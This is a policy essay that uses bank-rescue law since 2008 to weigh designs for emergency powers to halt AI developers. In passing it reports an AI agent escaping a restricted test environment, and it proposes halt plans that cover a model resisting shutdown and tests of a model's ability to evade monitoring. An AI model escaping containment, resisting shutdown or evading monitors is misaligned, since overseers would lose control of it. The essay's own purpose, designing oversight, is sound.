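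Critics argue that the limits barely constrain officials. Menon objects that neither statute contains an objective threshold for an emergency. The FDIC's exception was meant for threats to the whole financial system, yet officials used it for two banks that, according to the Congressional Research Service, few people had previously thought too big to fail. The Service adds that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own, and that officials with broad powers can have "itchy trigger fingers." Dodd-Frank put more restrictions on the Fed's lending than on the FDIC's exception, but the Fed still acted aggressively in 2020 and created a new program in 2023.

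The critics are right about the triggers. There is no sign that the words "unusual and exigent" or "serious adverse effects" have stopped officials from doing anything since 2010. That doesn't prove officials acted without good reason. The pandemic was plainly an emergency, and in 2023 officials had to decide before anyone could know whether the run would spread. They also didn't use the exception for First Republic when it failed, although it was slightly larger than Silicon Valley Bank.

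The limits on what officials may do have held much better. The Fed has made no emergency loan to rescue a single company since 2010. The FDIC has not guaranteed the debts of open banks, and the Treasury secretary's refusal ended several programs. Each of these rules concerns something an outsider can check, such as whether a bank is in receivership or the secretary has signed. The rules on collateral and insolvency were less effective because they let the lender value the collateral and largely define insolvency.

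The former officials' worst case, in which a large insurer or investment firm runs out of cash while the rest of the industry is healthy, remains untested. The Fed would struggle to justify a general lending program, and a loan to that company alone would be illegal. The government would have to use Title II for the first time, let the company go bankrupt or ask Congress for help. In July 2026 Kevin Warsh, the new Fed chair, criticized past bailouts but did not rule out future intervention, according to *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts* (Williams, 2026).

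### More reports, and perhaps a new exception

Congress returned to the subject in 2026 with the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, a law mainly about housing that took effect on July 11 without the president's signature (Orrick, *21st Century ROAD to Housing bill becomes law without president’s signature*, 2026). Section 905 does not change the trigger for the systemic risk exception, but it requires more explanation afterwards. A failed bank's regulator must report to Congress within 90 days on the bank's mismanagement and its own shortcomings as a supervisor, and must include its examination records (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, 2026).

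GAO's review also becomes broader. The *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act*, a separate bill with the same name as section 905 that the House passed in December 2025, would have given GAO 60 days for a first report and another 180 days for a second. On that timetable, the second report on Silicon Valley Bank would have been due in early November 2023, over a year before GAO published its fuller review.

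Some legislators, meanwhile, want to loosen the least-cost rule. The House's version of the housing bill would have let the FDIC accept a costlier sale of a failed bank to keep it from going to one of the giant global banks, but the final law left this out (Congressional Research Service, *Comparison of Selected Versions of H.R. 6644*). Another bill, the Main Street Capital Access Act, also contains a section called "Least Cost Exception." The House passed it 270 to 155 on July 21 and sent it to the Senate the next day (Real Estate Roundtable, *House Passes Main Street Capital Access Act with Bipartisan Support*, 2026).

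### Limits for an AI statute

Applying this record to AI requires inference, but it suggests that drafters should not expect the trigger alone to limit the power much. "Imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act is more precise than "unusual and exigent circumstances" because it includes numbers of deaths and dollars. But those numbers describe a future event, which the secretary of commerce would have to predict. An official already worried about a model would probably find that it met the test.

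Time limits should hold better because anyone can check whether they have expired. The FRONTIER Act limits a provisional order to 45 days, but its ban on a second order based on the same facts is easier to get around. If testers reported a new result on day 40, the secretary could argue that the facts had changed and start another 45 days. A limit of, say, 60 days of provisional orders per model in any year would leave less room for argument.

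A second approval seems worth requiring, and events in 2023 suggest it need not take long. Two boards and a cabinet secretary agreed within a day, although their staffs had been working on the problem since Friday. It helps if the two approvers have different responsibilities, as Mnuchin and the Fed did in 2020.

Congress could require its own approval for the longest halts, as it did for debt guarantees. TARP took thirteen days from draft to law, and the CARES Act passed about two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. A 45-day order would give Congress time to vote before it lapsed, and a final order would add up to 90 days. Congress might still fail to act while a model was unsafe. A fast-track procedure that guaranteed a vote would reduce that risk but not remove it.

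The FDIC's memo also sets a useful minimum standard for written reasons. It was written during a bank run, yet it runs to eight pages and gives figures that others could check and dispute. Anthropic received nothing like it in June 2026. After a halt, a review like the one in section 905 could examine the department's conduct as well as the developer's, and it could be due early enough to affect the next case.

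Limits on a power to halt an AI developer would have an advantage over the financial ones, because the developer would have a strong reason to contest each condition in court, including the vague ones. Hardly anyone had a reason to enforce the 2010 limits that way, because banks wanted the loans and depositors wanted their money. Even the 110 banks that paid for the 2023 rescue had probably benefited from a calmer market. But during a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, before a court could hear the developer's ordinary objections, the fixed limits would have to be the main restraint on the power.

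## Should an emergency power act on one firm or on the whole industry?

Under the 2010 reforms, Title II deals with one failing company at a time, while the Fed can use Section 13(3) only for lending programs open to many companies. The FRONTIER Act has an equivalent of Title II, an order to a single developer, but nothing like Section 13(3).

### Zhang's objection

Zhang argues that taking over failing firms one by one cannot stop a system-wide panic. Suppose twenty banks have lost money on similar bonds, and depositors are leaving all of them. On Friday the FDIC takes over the weakest. By Monday, depositors at the other nineteen know only that a bank much like theirs has failed, so they still have reason to withdraw. A guarantee or lending program covering all twenty banks would reassure all their depositors at once. The Fed did something close to this in March 2023, when it offered loans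 to the whole banking industry.

Some companies do fail alone. Zhang gives two examples in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*: Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that made bad oil loans and nearly collapsed in 1984, and Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost heavily on borrowed money in 1998. Title II might have suited either. But he adds that officials can't be sure at the time that the trouble is isolated. Silicon Valley Bank looked unusual in 2023, and officials still feared that its failure would spread.

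His argument shows that Title II isn't enough, but not that it's unnecessary. If a large insurer ran out of cash while its competitors were healthy, the government would still need a tool for acting on that one firm.

### Nine banks at one table

The Treasury faced the same choice in October 2008, when it decided to buy shares in banks. On October 13, Henry Paulson called the heads of nine large institutions to a meeting and asked them all to accept government money. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo received $25 billion each, and Bank of America $15 billion. Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley received $10 billion each, Bank of New York Mellon $3 billion and State Street $2 billion.

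Paulson wanted all nine banks to take the money because lenders would have seen a bank that took it alone as being in trouble. They might then have pulled out, causing the run that the rescue was meant to prevent. If strong and weak banks all took the money, lenders would not be able to tell from that which ones were weak.

Critics later objected that the government had pressed healthy banks into the program. Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, said at the meeting that his bank didn't need the money. According to the Treasury's talking points, which became public in 2009, regulators would require any bank that turned down the capital to take it anyway. The shares paid the government 5 percent a year at first, so Wells Fargo owed $1.25 billion a year. TARP's special inspector general complained instead that officials had called all nine banks healthy in public while privately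 worrying about some of them.

The joint rescue also didn't hide the weak banks for long. Citigroup needed another $20 billion by late November, and Bank of America needed the same in January. Still, pressing the stronger banks to take part seems defensible. They benefited from a calmer market, and five of the nine banks repaid the government in June 2009. Stopping a sound AI developer's work for months would do it much more harm, and it couldn't get the time back.

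The bank holiday of 1933, which Zhang also discusses, is a closer precedent for an industry-wide halt. Two days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, sound or not. His legal basis, a 1917 law about trading with enemies in wartime, was doubtful, but Congress approved the closure three days later. Banks began to reopen on March 13 as officials licensed them, and customers brought their cash back. The closure hurt sound banks only briefly, and no bank could take customers from another while both were shut.

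### Why a halted developer's rivals gain

A bank's failure usually hurts its competitors because their own depositors become nervous, but when an AI developer has to stop, its competitors gain, because customers need a working model and can often switch to another company's within days. Developers already worry about this when they stop voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost."

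An order against one developer still has clear advantages. Officials can act as soon as they have evidence about one model, and a judge can examine that evidence without assessing a whole industry. A mistake hurts only one company and its customers. But if rival models are equally dangerous, the order may only shift the danger to them. By Anthropic's account, this is roughly what happened in June 2026, when the government's directive took Fable 5 off the market although other public models could do the same things.

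Pausing the whole industry keeps rivals from gaining an advantage over a halted firm and removes the temptation to rush out a new model while a competitor is offline. But it also stops companies against which officials have no evidence, and it cuts off customers who might otherwise have moved to a safe model.

Suppose each of five developers earns $2 billion a month in profit from its newest model. Halting one of them for 45 days costs about $3 billion. Halting all five costs $15 billion, of which $12 billion falls on the four companies that officials have no evidence against. If each of those four has a 5 percent chance of sharing the first developer's flaw, the general pause stops an average of 0.2 additional dangerous models. If the chance is 80 percent because all five trained on the same corrupted data, it stops about three. The case for a general pause therefore depends heavily on whether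 officials know what caused the flaw.

### The same flaw in every leading model

The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a catastrophic risk by the harm that "a frontier developer's" work on "a frontier model" might contribute to, so to stop five companies, the secretary of commerce would have to make a determination about each one.

Suppose that on March 1 testers find a prompt that gets detailed help with a biological weapon from the first of five models. The secretary issues a provisional order that day. The testers then need two days for each of the other four models, partly because some are unreleased and the developers have to arrange access. If the secretary issues each order as the results come in, the fifth developer stops on March 9, eight days after the first. Officials could wait and issue all five orders together, but then a model they already knew to be dangerous would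 keep running for those eight days.

After that, each case would proceed separately, with its own hearing if the developer asked for one. Separate orders have the advantage of rewarding quick repairs, because a company that fixed its model early could return to the market early.

If the companies' models shared a flaw, each company could also argue more convincingly that its model's help is already publicly available, because it could point to four competitors offering the same help. This argument would sound better as the danger became more widespread. Congress should state that help from other frontier models doesn't count as publicly available.

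Separate orders would work worst when the danger comes from several companies together rather than from any single model. Each company might be using AI to develop the next model slightly faster than its staff could check the results. Perhaps none of them would meet the bill's test of an imminent catastrophic risk, but none would want to slow down alone.

### Limits agreed among the labs

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers handle this problem by agreement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that no company would cross until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits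 on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

Constantin notes that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the proposal does include a measure, but it can't restrain anyone until it also has a number and an inspector.

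Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If that probability improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this example falls from about 2.30 to 2.08. An agreed perplexity limit would be something like the capital ratio that regulators use to decide when to close a bank.

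Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which the model practices tasks and gets feedback on the results.

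OpenAI's older models show how much this leaves out. The scores below combine many tests of ability. They come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
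| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no downside by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. If a rule restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. He wants developers to track three more things: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

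In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development. To show how a company could game the limit, they point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would be reassuringly high despite its capability.

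These objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone. But Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements," and had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Kaplan's extra measures probably track the danger better, but they would require more judgment, and since 2010 the financial rules that outsiders could easily check have held up best.

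Neither company wants to slow down alone, so both want governments or competitors to be involved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he instead proposes a law that would include speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human direction.

The government has already gathered the industry once, when AI company leaders sat around one White House table on September 29 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The meeting somewhat resembled Paulson's with the nine banks, but Paulson had money to offer and regulators who could insist, while the AI accord was voluntary. Basu sums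 up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

### Starting with one developer

A statute could combine the two approaches by allowing an order against one company first, then an industry-wide order on stronger evidence. No published bill does this, so the details here are inference.

In the biological weapon example, the secretary would halt the first developer on March 1. The same day, officials would confidentially send the test to the other four developers, who would have to run it in front of government specialists and report the results by March 4. If only one more model failed, the secretary would issue a second individual order. If most failed, or if investigators traced the flaw to something all five shared, the secretary could ask for an industry order.

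That order should require a second agency's approval and a written finding that individual orders would not be enough. It should last only a short time, perhaps 14 days, and each company should be able to resume as soon as its own model passed, as banks did in 1933. A company that had already passed by March 4 would not have to stop.

Congress should fix in advance which companies an industry order covers, for instance all those above the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. The Fed's five-borrower minimum guards against favoring one company. An AI order also needs protection against targeting one, because officials could write a supposedly general rule that hit one company or spared another.

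The delay between the two stages is the main drawback. Four possibly dangerous models would run for three more days, which might be too long if people were already using the prompt. The statute could let officials go straight to an industry order when they had direct evidence that several models were dangerous, but suspicion alone shouldn't be enough.

An industry order also wouldn't have to shut everything down. If only one model were dangerous, officials might still worry that rivals would gain an advantage while its developer was halted. They could let the rivals keep serving customers but forbid them to train or release anything above an agreed capability limit during the halt. This would protect the halted company's position with much less disruption than a full pause, but only if developers and officials had agreed on a usable measure of capability before the emergency.

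## Do credible emergency powers change how firms behave before a crisis?

A standby power might provide most of its benefit without anyone using it. If a company's owners and lenders expect to lose money when officials step in, they have a reason to keep the company out of trouble. Because the government has never used Title II, economists have looked for its effects in how banks lend and what they pay to borrow.

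### Why lenders matter

Suppose a bank has borrowed $10 billion from bondholders. It could switch to riskier loans that earn $50 million more a year but raise its yearly chance of failure from 1 percent to 3 percent. If it failed, the bondholders would lose 40 percent of their money, so the switch adds $80 million a year to their expected losses. If they think they would bear those losses, they will want about $80 million more a year in interest, and the switch would be unprofitable for the bank.

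If the bondholders are instead 95 percent sure that the government would rescue them, they ask for only $4 million more, and the bank makes the switch.

Economists call this pressure from lenders "market discipline." Managers also have reason to be cautious, because they could lose their jobs and two years' pay in a Title II takeover. But these pressures work only if lenders and managers believe that officials would go through with a takeover.

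### Safer banks, except the largest

The FDIC could already seize insured banks before 2010, so Title II changed little for groups that consisted almost entirely of an insured bank. It mattered much more to groups with large businesses outside the insured bank. *Resolution threats and bank discipline* (Ignatowski and Korte, 2014) compares these two kinds of group over the eight quarters before and after the law.

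Their main measure was the z-score, which shows roughly how far a bank is from failure. Economists usually calculate it by adding a bank's profit and capital, both as percentages of its assets, and dividing the total by how much the profit tends to vary. If profit is 1 percent, capital is 9 percent and profit typically varies by 0.5 percentage points, the z-score is 20.

The z-scores of the affected banks rose by more than 7 percent on average, while those of the other banks hardly changed. For the bank in the example, a rise of that size is like raising its capital from 9 percent of assets to 9.7 percent. The affected banks also shifted their new lending toward safer borrowers, and their parent companies' share prices became less volatile.

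For the largest and most important banks, Ignatowski and Korte found no such effect. They attribute this to investors' doubts that officials would ever wind one up. The result for the other banks is encouraging but may overstate Title II's effect, because groups with big nonbank businesses were probably also the most exposed to other parts of Dodd-Frank, such as its limits on trading.

### What the giants pay to borrow

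In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) studied six of the largest American banks. They used accounts and the prices of debt, shares and share options to estimate how likely each bank was to become insolvent. From what lenders charged for that risk, they then inferred how likely lenders thought a rescue was.

*Still too big to fail?* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that before the 2008 crisis, markets implied only a 5 percent chance that the government would let creditors of a bank considered too big to fail take losses. That figure rose to about 10 percent after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20 percent. For a given risk of insolvency, the banks' borrowing costs rose by roughly 170 percent. Yet the chance of a rescue, as estimated by the model, still averaged about 87 percent.

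A bank's borrowing costs can rise sharply while a rescue remains likely, and the bank may still not change what it does. In the earlier example, if lenders lower their estimate of the chance of a rescue from 95 to 87 percent, the extra interest rises by 160 percent, from $4 million to $10.4 million. But the riskier loans still earn $50 million more, so the bank would still make them.

Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, separated the causes differently, reasoning that if lenders charge a bank more even though it has become less likely to default, they must expect to lose more when it does. The extra interest that large American banks paid on unsecured debt was 0.34 percentage points higher after 2010 than before 2008. Lower expectations of a rescue added 0.28 points and weaker business conditions added 0.18, while stricter capital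 rules took away 0.12. These estimates depend heavily on the model, but they agree with Acharya and Anginer's finding that lenders to large financial firms responded less to risk than lenders to small ones before regulators put Dodd-Frank into effect. That difference disappeared after 2012.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from 24 countries, published the broadest assessment. Its final report, FSB (2021), concluded that the reforms had reduced reckless risk-taking and the danger to the wider financial system. The draft, FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), shows that the world's most important banks had become stronger, raising their highest-quality capital from between 6 and 9 percent of risk-adjusted assets in 2012 to around 14 percent or more by 2019. Credit rating agencies had also reduced how much they raised banks' ratings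 for expected government support.

But the draft also found that big banks could still borrow more cheaply than other banks, and that their advantage was at least as large as before the 2008 crisis. Investors charged riskier banks more for debt that could take losses in a bail-in, but not when markets were confident, which is probably when banks most need the discipline. The FSB also acknowledged that its evidence was indirect, because so few banks had gone through the new procedures. Hellwig (2021) replied to the draft in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, writing that too-big-to-fail "is still with us."

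### What the failures of 2023 did to the threat

*Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Stress of 2023* (Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende, 2024) uses weekly data covering 80 percent of American bank assets to track how depositors with more than the insured amount responded to the bank failures that began in March 2023. Deposits at the largest banks grew faster than at small ones in the weeks when banks failed, by about 3 percentage points in March and 2 in May, although the large banks weren't offering better interest rates.

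Monthly figures for banks with at least $100 billion in assets support the same conclusion. In March, uninsured deposits rose at the global giants compared with the other banks, while insured deposits fell. The giants' finances explained only part of their advantage. Caglio and colleagues therefore think that stricter supervision and a belief that these banks would be rescued both contributed, though they could not say how much each did. Still, these depositors seem unlikely to have expected Title II to be used on a giant bank.

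The clearest evidence comes from Switzerland, where Credit Suisse failed the same month. Officials had a plan to impose losses on its bondholders, and the order was ready to sign, but they instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS with a government guarantee of up to 9 billion francs. They wiped out the bank's riskiest bonds, known as AT1, but spared the next layer, the bail-in bonds.

*The credibility of bail-in* (Di Stefano, Lengwiler and Rishabh, 2026) examined how this affected 94 other banks in 22 European countries. A bail-in bond normally loses money only if the AT1 bonds have already taken losses and officials then decide to continue. AT1 bonds carry only the first of these risks, so the paper estimated the change in the second by taking the percentage change in the extra interest on bail-in bonds and subtracting the change for AT1 bonds. In the eurozone, the extra interest fell by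 about 13 percent on bail-in bonds and about 5 percent on AT1 bonds, so the perceived chance that officials would continue fell by roughly 8 percent.

The extra interest on safer bonds hardly moved, which suggests that investors had not changed their minds about whether banks would fail. But they paid less attention to individual banks. The prices of a bank's bail-in bonds reacted about a third less to its earnings announcements than before. Swiss officials seem to have weakened the threat of bail-in across Europe by setting aside one plan.

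### Living wills

Title I of Dodd-Frank requires the largest financial companies to file living wills, which explain how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy without wider harm. The full versions reportedly run to tens of thousands of pages, and JPMorgan claimed to have more than a thousand employees working on its plan (Suska 2017, *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime*). A plan has to work in three economic scenarios, one of them severe, and can't assume a government rescue.

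If the Fed and the FDIC both find a plan "not credible," the company must fix it. If it fails to, they can require it to hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth. After another two years they can make it sell parts of its business.

The agencies used these powers slowly. In August 2014 the FDIC rejected the plans of eleven companies for relying on unrealistic assumptions and failing to identify the changes they needed to make. The Fed didn't join the FDIC, so the companies couldn't be penalized. In April 2016 both agencies rejected the plans of JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, the Fed alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, and only Citigroup's satisfied both agencies.

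The agencies also published their letters to the banks. JPMorgan had estimated its cash needs for only the first seven days after a bankruptcy filing, and had ignored the possibility that foreign governments would freeze its subsidiaries' money. It also hadn't worked out how to close its trading positions if major trading partners refused to deal with it.

The five banks had until October 1 to fix their plans or face possible restrictions, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Peter Conti-Brown and Michael S. Barr on Banks' 'Living Wills'*. In December the agencies found Wells Fargo's new plan still inadequate. They barred the bank from setting up new international units or buying nonbank companies, and gave it until March to try again.

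It is harder to say how far the banks themselves changed. Zhang cites a study of one large bank that streamlined its operations and shrank where it could. The FSB thinks planning and closer supervision gave officials much better information. But in 2020 the average large global bank still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 countries.

Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, called living wills a "sham, meaningless boilerplate, and box checking." Suska concedes that they can't solve the too-big-to-fail problem, and that nobody should expect a bank to write a plan that officials could use as written in a crisis. Suska defends them for smaller benefits: better communication with regulators, more data, clearer accountability and a nudge for executives to think about failure.

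Zhang accepts that such benefits might exist but finds the argument "not convincing," because improving how banks are run is so hard. Silicon Valley Bank filed a living will in 2022, under a separate FDIC rule for insured banks. When it failed a few months later, officials set the plan aside, and FDIC staff still had to rush to gather records for bidders.

The 2016 letters support Suska, since regulators found a real flaw, planning for only seven days, without a crisis. Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows that a plan may help little in a crisis if nobody has practiced it.

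### A halt plan for an AI developer

Nobody has studied whether a standby halt power would make AI developers more careful, so applying this evidence to them requires inference. The threat would have to be believable, and the government showed in June 2026 that it was willing to force a model off the market. The threat would also have to depend on the developer's conduct. If Anthropic is right that rival models could do the same things as Fable 5, being safer than its competitors would not have protected it, and such a threat gives developers little reason to take care.

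A halt plan, filed in advance like a living will, could cover much more than the shutdown controls in the AI Kill Switch Act.

| A bank's living will | A developer's halt plan |
|---|---|
| How the company could go bankrupt without wider harm | How to stop each model without stopping the others |
| Its subsidiaries, main trading partners and pledged assets | Every copy of the weights, who has access, and which customers depend on each model |
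| Three economic scenarios | A stolen copy, a newly discovered flaw and a model that resists shutdown |
| No reliance on a government rescue | No reliance on the suspect model to write code or guard systems |

Officials should test the plan as well as read it. They could tell a developer, without warning, to switch off its newest model for 2 percent of its customers for an hour. They would then measure how long the model took to stop and check that hospitals using an older model saw no disruption.

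If a developer failed the test, the Wells Fargo penalty would be a good one to copy. Officials could forbid the developer to start a training run larger than its last until it had fixed the problem. This would matter a lot to a fast-growing company, and officials wouldn't have to prove that any particular model was dangerous. They should publish the standard for passing first. Suska notes that Congress never defined "credible" for living wills, and urges regulators to define "not credible" before a bank sues them as MetLife did.

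Developers would also have a financial reason to separate their systems. In the takeover example, the hospitals' model, Alder, earned $100 million a month and Birch earned $400 million. A 45-day halt of Birch would cost the developer $600 million in revenue if Alder could keep running, and $750 million if Birch could not be stopped without stopping Alder too.

Lenders could add some pressure to prepare for a halt. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of debt and a 4 percent chance of being halted each year, and lenders would lose a quarter of their money in a halt. They would charge an extra $200 million a year for that risk. If tested controls and separate systems shortened halts enough to cut the possible loss to 5 percent, the extra charge would fall to $40 million a year.

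The $160 million saving is worthwhile, but a developer earning $2 billion a month from its newest model would make that much in less than three days. Pressure from lenders therefore couldn't replace the tests and penalties, and lenders would have even less reason to apply it if a compensation pool kept halted developers solvent. Lenders would also need to know how well each developer had done in its tests, and the FSB found that investors in banks often lacked that kind of information.

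### How a halt power could backfire

A developer that fears a halt might hide an incident that could cause one. Suppose reporting an incident brings a 5 percent chance of a halt that would cost the developer $3 billion, for an expected cost of $150 million. If officials would discover only one in five unreported incidents, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $750 million for reporting to be cheaper.

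The evidence from banks is mixed. The unrealistic plans that the FDIC rejected in 2014 suggest that companies will file flattering paperwork if they can. On the other hand, although banks could have improved their z-scores by hiding losses, it would have been harder to fake the steadier share prices that Ignatowski and Korte also found.

A company might also rush to finish its work before an order arrived. The same study gives some evidence against this, because the affected banks made safer loans after 2010. But none of those banks expected officials to intervene within days. The threat of an order could make a company more cautious for years and still cause it to rush once an order seemed imminent.

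Lenders and customers may rush too. In *Bank Resolution Regimes and Systemic Risk*, Beck, Radev and Schnabel compared banks in 22 countries and found that after a shock such as Lehman's default, the danger banks posed to the financial system rose more in countries with more comprehensive powers to deal with failing banks. One likely reason is that lenders who expect to take losses leave sooner. An AI developer's customers could do much less damage by leaving, so the greater worry is what the developer does after a warning. Congress could forbid the developer to train the suspect model further or make new copies of its weights from the moment it received notice under the FRONTIER Act.

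The best-supported worry is that risky work would move beyond regulators' reach. Falasconi cites research showing that after American regulators clarified their guidance on loans to heavily indebted companies, closely supervised banks made fewer of these loans and other lenders made them instead. The FSB wants regulators to keep monitoring this shift away from banks. In AI, work could similarly move to laboratories below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold.

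These studies are less informative about developers moving abroad. A developer could train its models in another country but would probably still want American customers, so Congress could make compliance a condition of selling to them. That condition would not apply to a model that a developer trained and used only abroad.

Finally, a developer might try to become too useful to halt. Banks offer some reassurance. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a 2020 note by Darrell Duffie, says the prospect of a rescue no longer leads the giant banks to expand rapidly on cheap borrowed money. But depositors moved to those banks in 2023, which shows how the advantage of seeming too big to fail can grow without any plan by the company. If hospitals and government departments all chose the developer that officials seemed least likely to switch off, each new customer would make a halt harder to order. The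 best protection would be to make sure those customers had a substitute ready, and to test that too.

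## Why has Orderly Liquidation Authority been neither used nor repealed?

Title II became law in July 2010, and the government has never used it (Zhang, June 2026). The House has since voted to abolish the power, and the first Trump administration reviewed it and decided to keep it. A power to halt an AI developer might also sit idle for years, so it helps to know why this one has stayed on the books and what condition it is in.

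### Was March 2023 a missed opportunity?

Zhang thinks Silicon Valley Bank gave officials a good chance to try the post-2008 procedures. With about $200 billion in assets, the bank was not very large by American standards, and it had few close ties to the rest of the economy because it mostly served technology companies. If its living will seemed too risky to follow, he argues, the FDIC could have used Title II. Officials instead protected all depositors and offered emergency loans to the whole industry.

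But they could not use Title II on the bank itself, because it excludes insured banks. FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2023), an evaluation by the agency's inspector general, notes that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank therefore fell under ordinary bank law. At most, the FDIC could have taken over a parent company. That would probably have helped depositors little, because Silicon Valley Bank's parent was too small for the rule that makes the largest groups hold long-term debt to absorb losses. The parent filed for ordinary bankruptcy a week after the bank closed.

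There may have been few occasions to use Title II. The House Financial Services Committee's *To Repeal Title II of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform* (2016) includes a cost estimate in which the Congressional Budget Office judged the probability of needing it in any one year to be small. If that probability were 3 percent, there would be a 61 percent chance of sixteen years without a case, even if officials were willing to act.

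### Fear of going first

Whatever the law allowed in 2023, Zhang sees an "exceedingly low probability" that officials will try an untested tool in a panic. They can't tell whether the trouble will spread, and a mistake could put millions of people out of work. Meanwhile, people with money at stake demand a rescue. On the day Silicon Valley Bank closed, the investor David Sacks, who later gave the government's account of its directive against Anthropic, called on officials to "announce that all depositors will be safe." Swiss officials set aside a prepared plan when Credit Suisse failed the same month.

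Yet officials have used new measures during panics. In September 2008, Henry Paulson used a five-week-old seizure power to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In March 2023, officials used the systemic risk exception on failed banks for the first time, and the Fed created a new lending program in a weekend. All of these measures protected lenders or depositors. Title II would impose losses on some lenders while others watched and decided whether to pull their money out. Officials may fear causing such a run more than they fear using an untested power, and if so, practice would solve only part of the problem.

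This makes it hard to apply Zhang's argument to AI halts. Stopping one model costs its developer money but gives other companies' lenders little reason to panic. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an untested interpretation of export law against Anthropic three days after the company released its models. A first halt might therefore come too easily, on too little evidence. Seizing a whole developer would be more like using Title II, and officials would probably hesitate much longer.

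### Practice on smaller companies

Zhang proposes practicing on companies that are almost too big to fail. He would lower the regime's size threshold from $250 billion in assets to, say, $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. A threshold of $100 billion would cover only 34, leaving few chances to practice. Lowering it below about $10 billion would prove nothing to investors, because 373 banks smaller than that have failed since 2010 without special treatment.

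The Fed's record gives him some support. It set up six emergency lending programs over nine months during the 2008 crisis, designing many of them from scratch. In 2020 it had those programs to copy and launched thirteen in two months.

Title II has no size threshold, however, and the $250 billion figure appears to come from the rules on living wills. The law already lets officials take over a $30 billion financial company if its bankruptcy would seriously harm the country's financial stability, but most bankruptcies of that size would not. Congress would have to relax that condition for the law to cover them, and the government would then be taking companies from their owners partly to train its staff. Zhang thinks Congress is unlikely to adopt his proposal.

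Experience with small cases also doesn't necessarily prepare an agency for large ones. The FDIC had handled thousands of bank failures before 2023, but its inspector general later found that its readiness for the failure of large regional banks was "not sufficiently mature," according to Banking Dive. The agency had fallen short on planning, training and exercises, the ABA Banking Journal reports.

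An AI statute could make it easier for officials to practice using their powers by allowing small measures for small problems. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act allows partial restrictions, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act covers some incidents that harm nobody, so officials could gain experience under it by issuing brief, limited orders. Each order would still have to respond to a real incident and be proportionate to it.

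### The case for repeal

H.R. 4894 would have repealed Title II without replacing it. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill on April 13, 2016, by 34 votes to 22. In its report, the committee argued that the FDIC could borrow as much as $2 trillion to deal with one of the largest institutions. If the failed company couldn't repay, its competitors would have to, and they would pass the cost on to their customers. The bridge company would pay no taxes, giving it an advantage over companies that had not failed. Richard Fisher, a former president of the Dallas Fed, had told the committee that the arrangement "looks, sounds, and tastes like a taxpayer bailout."

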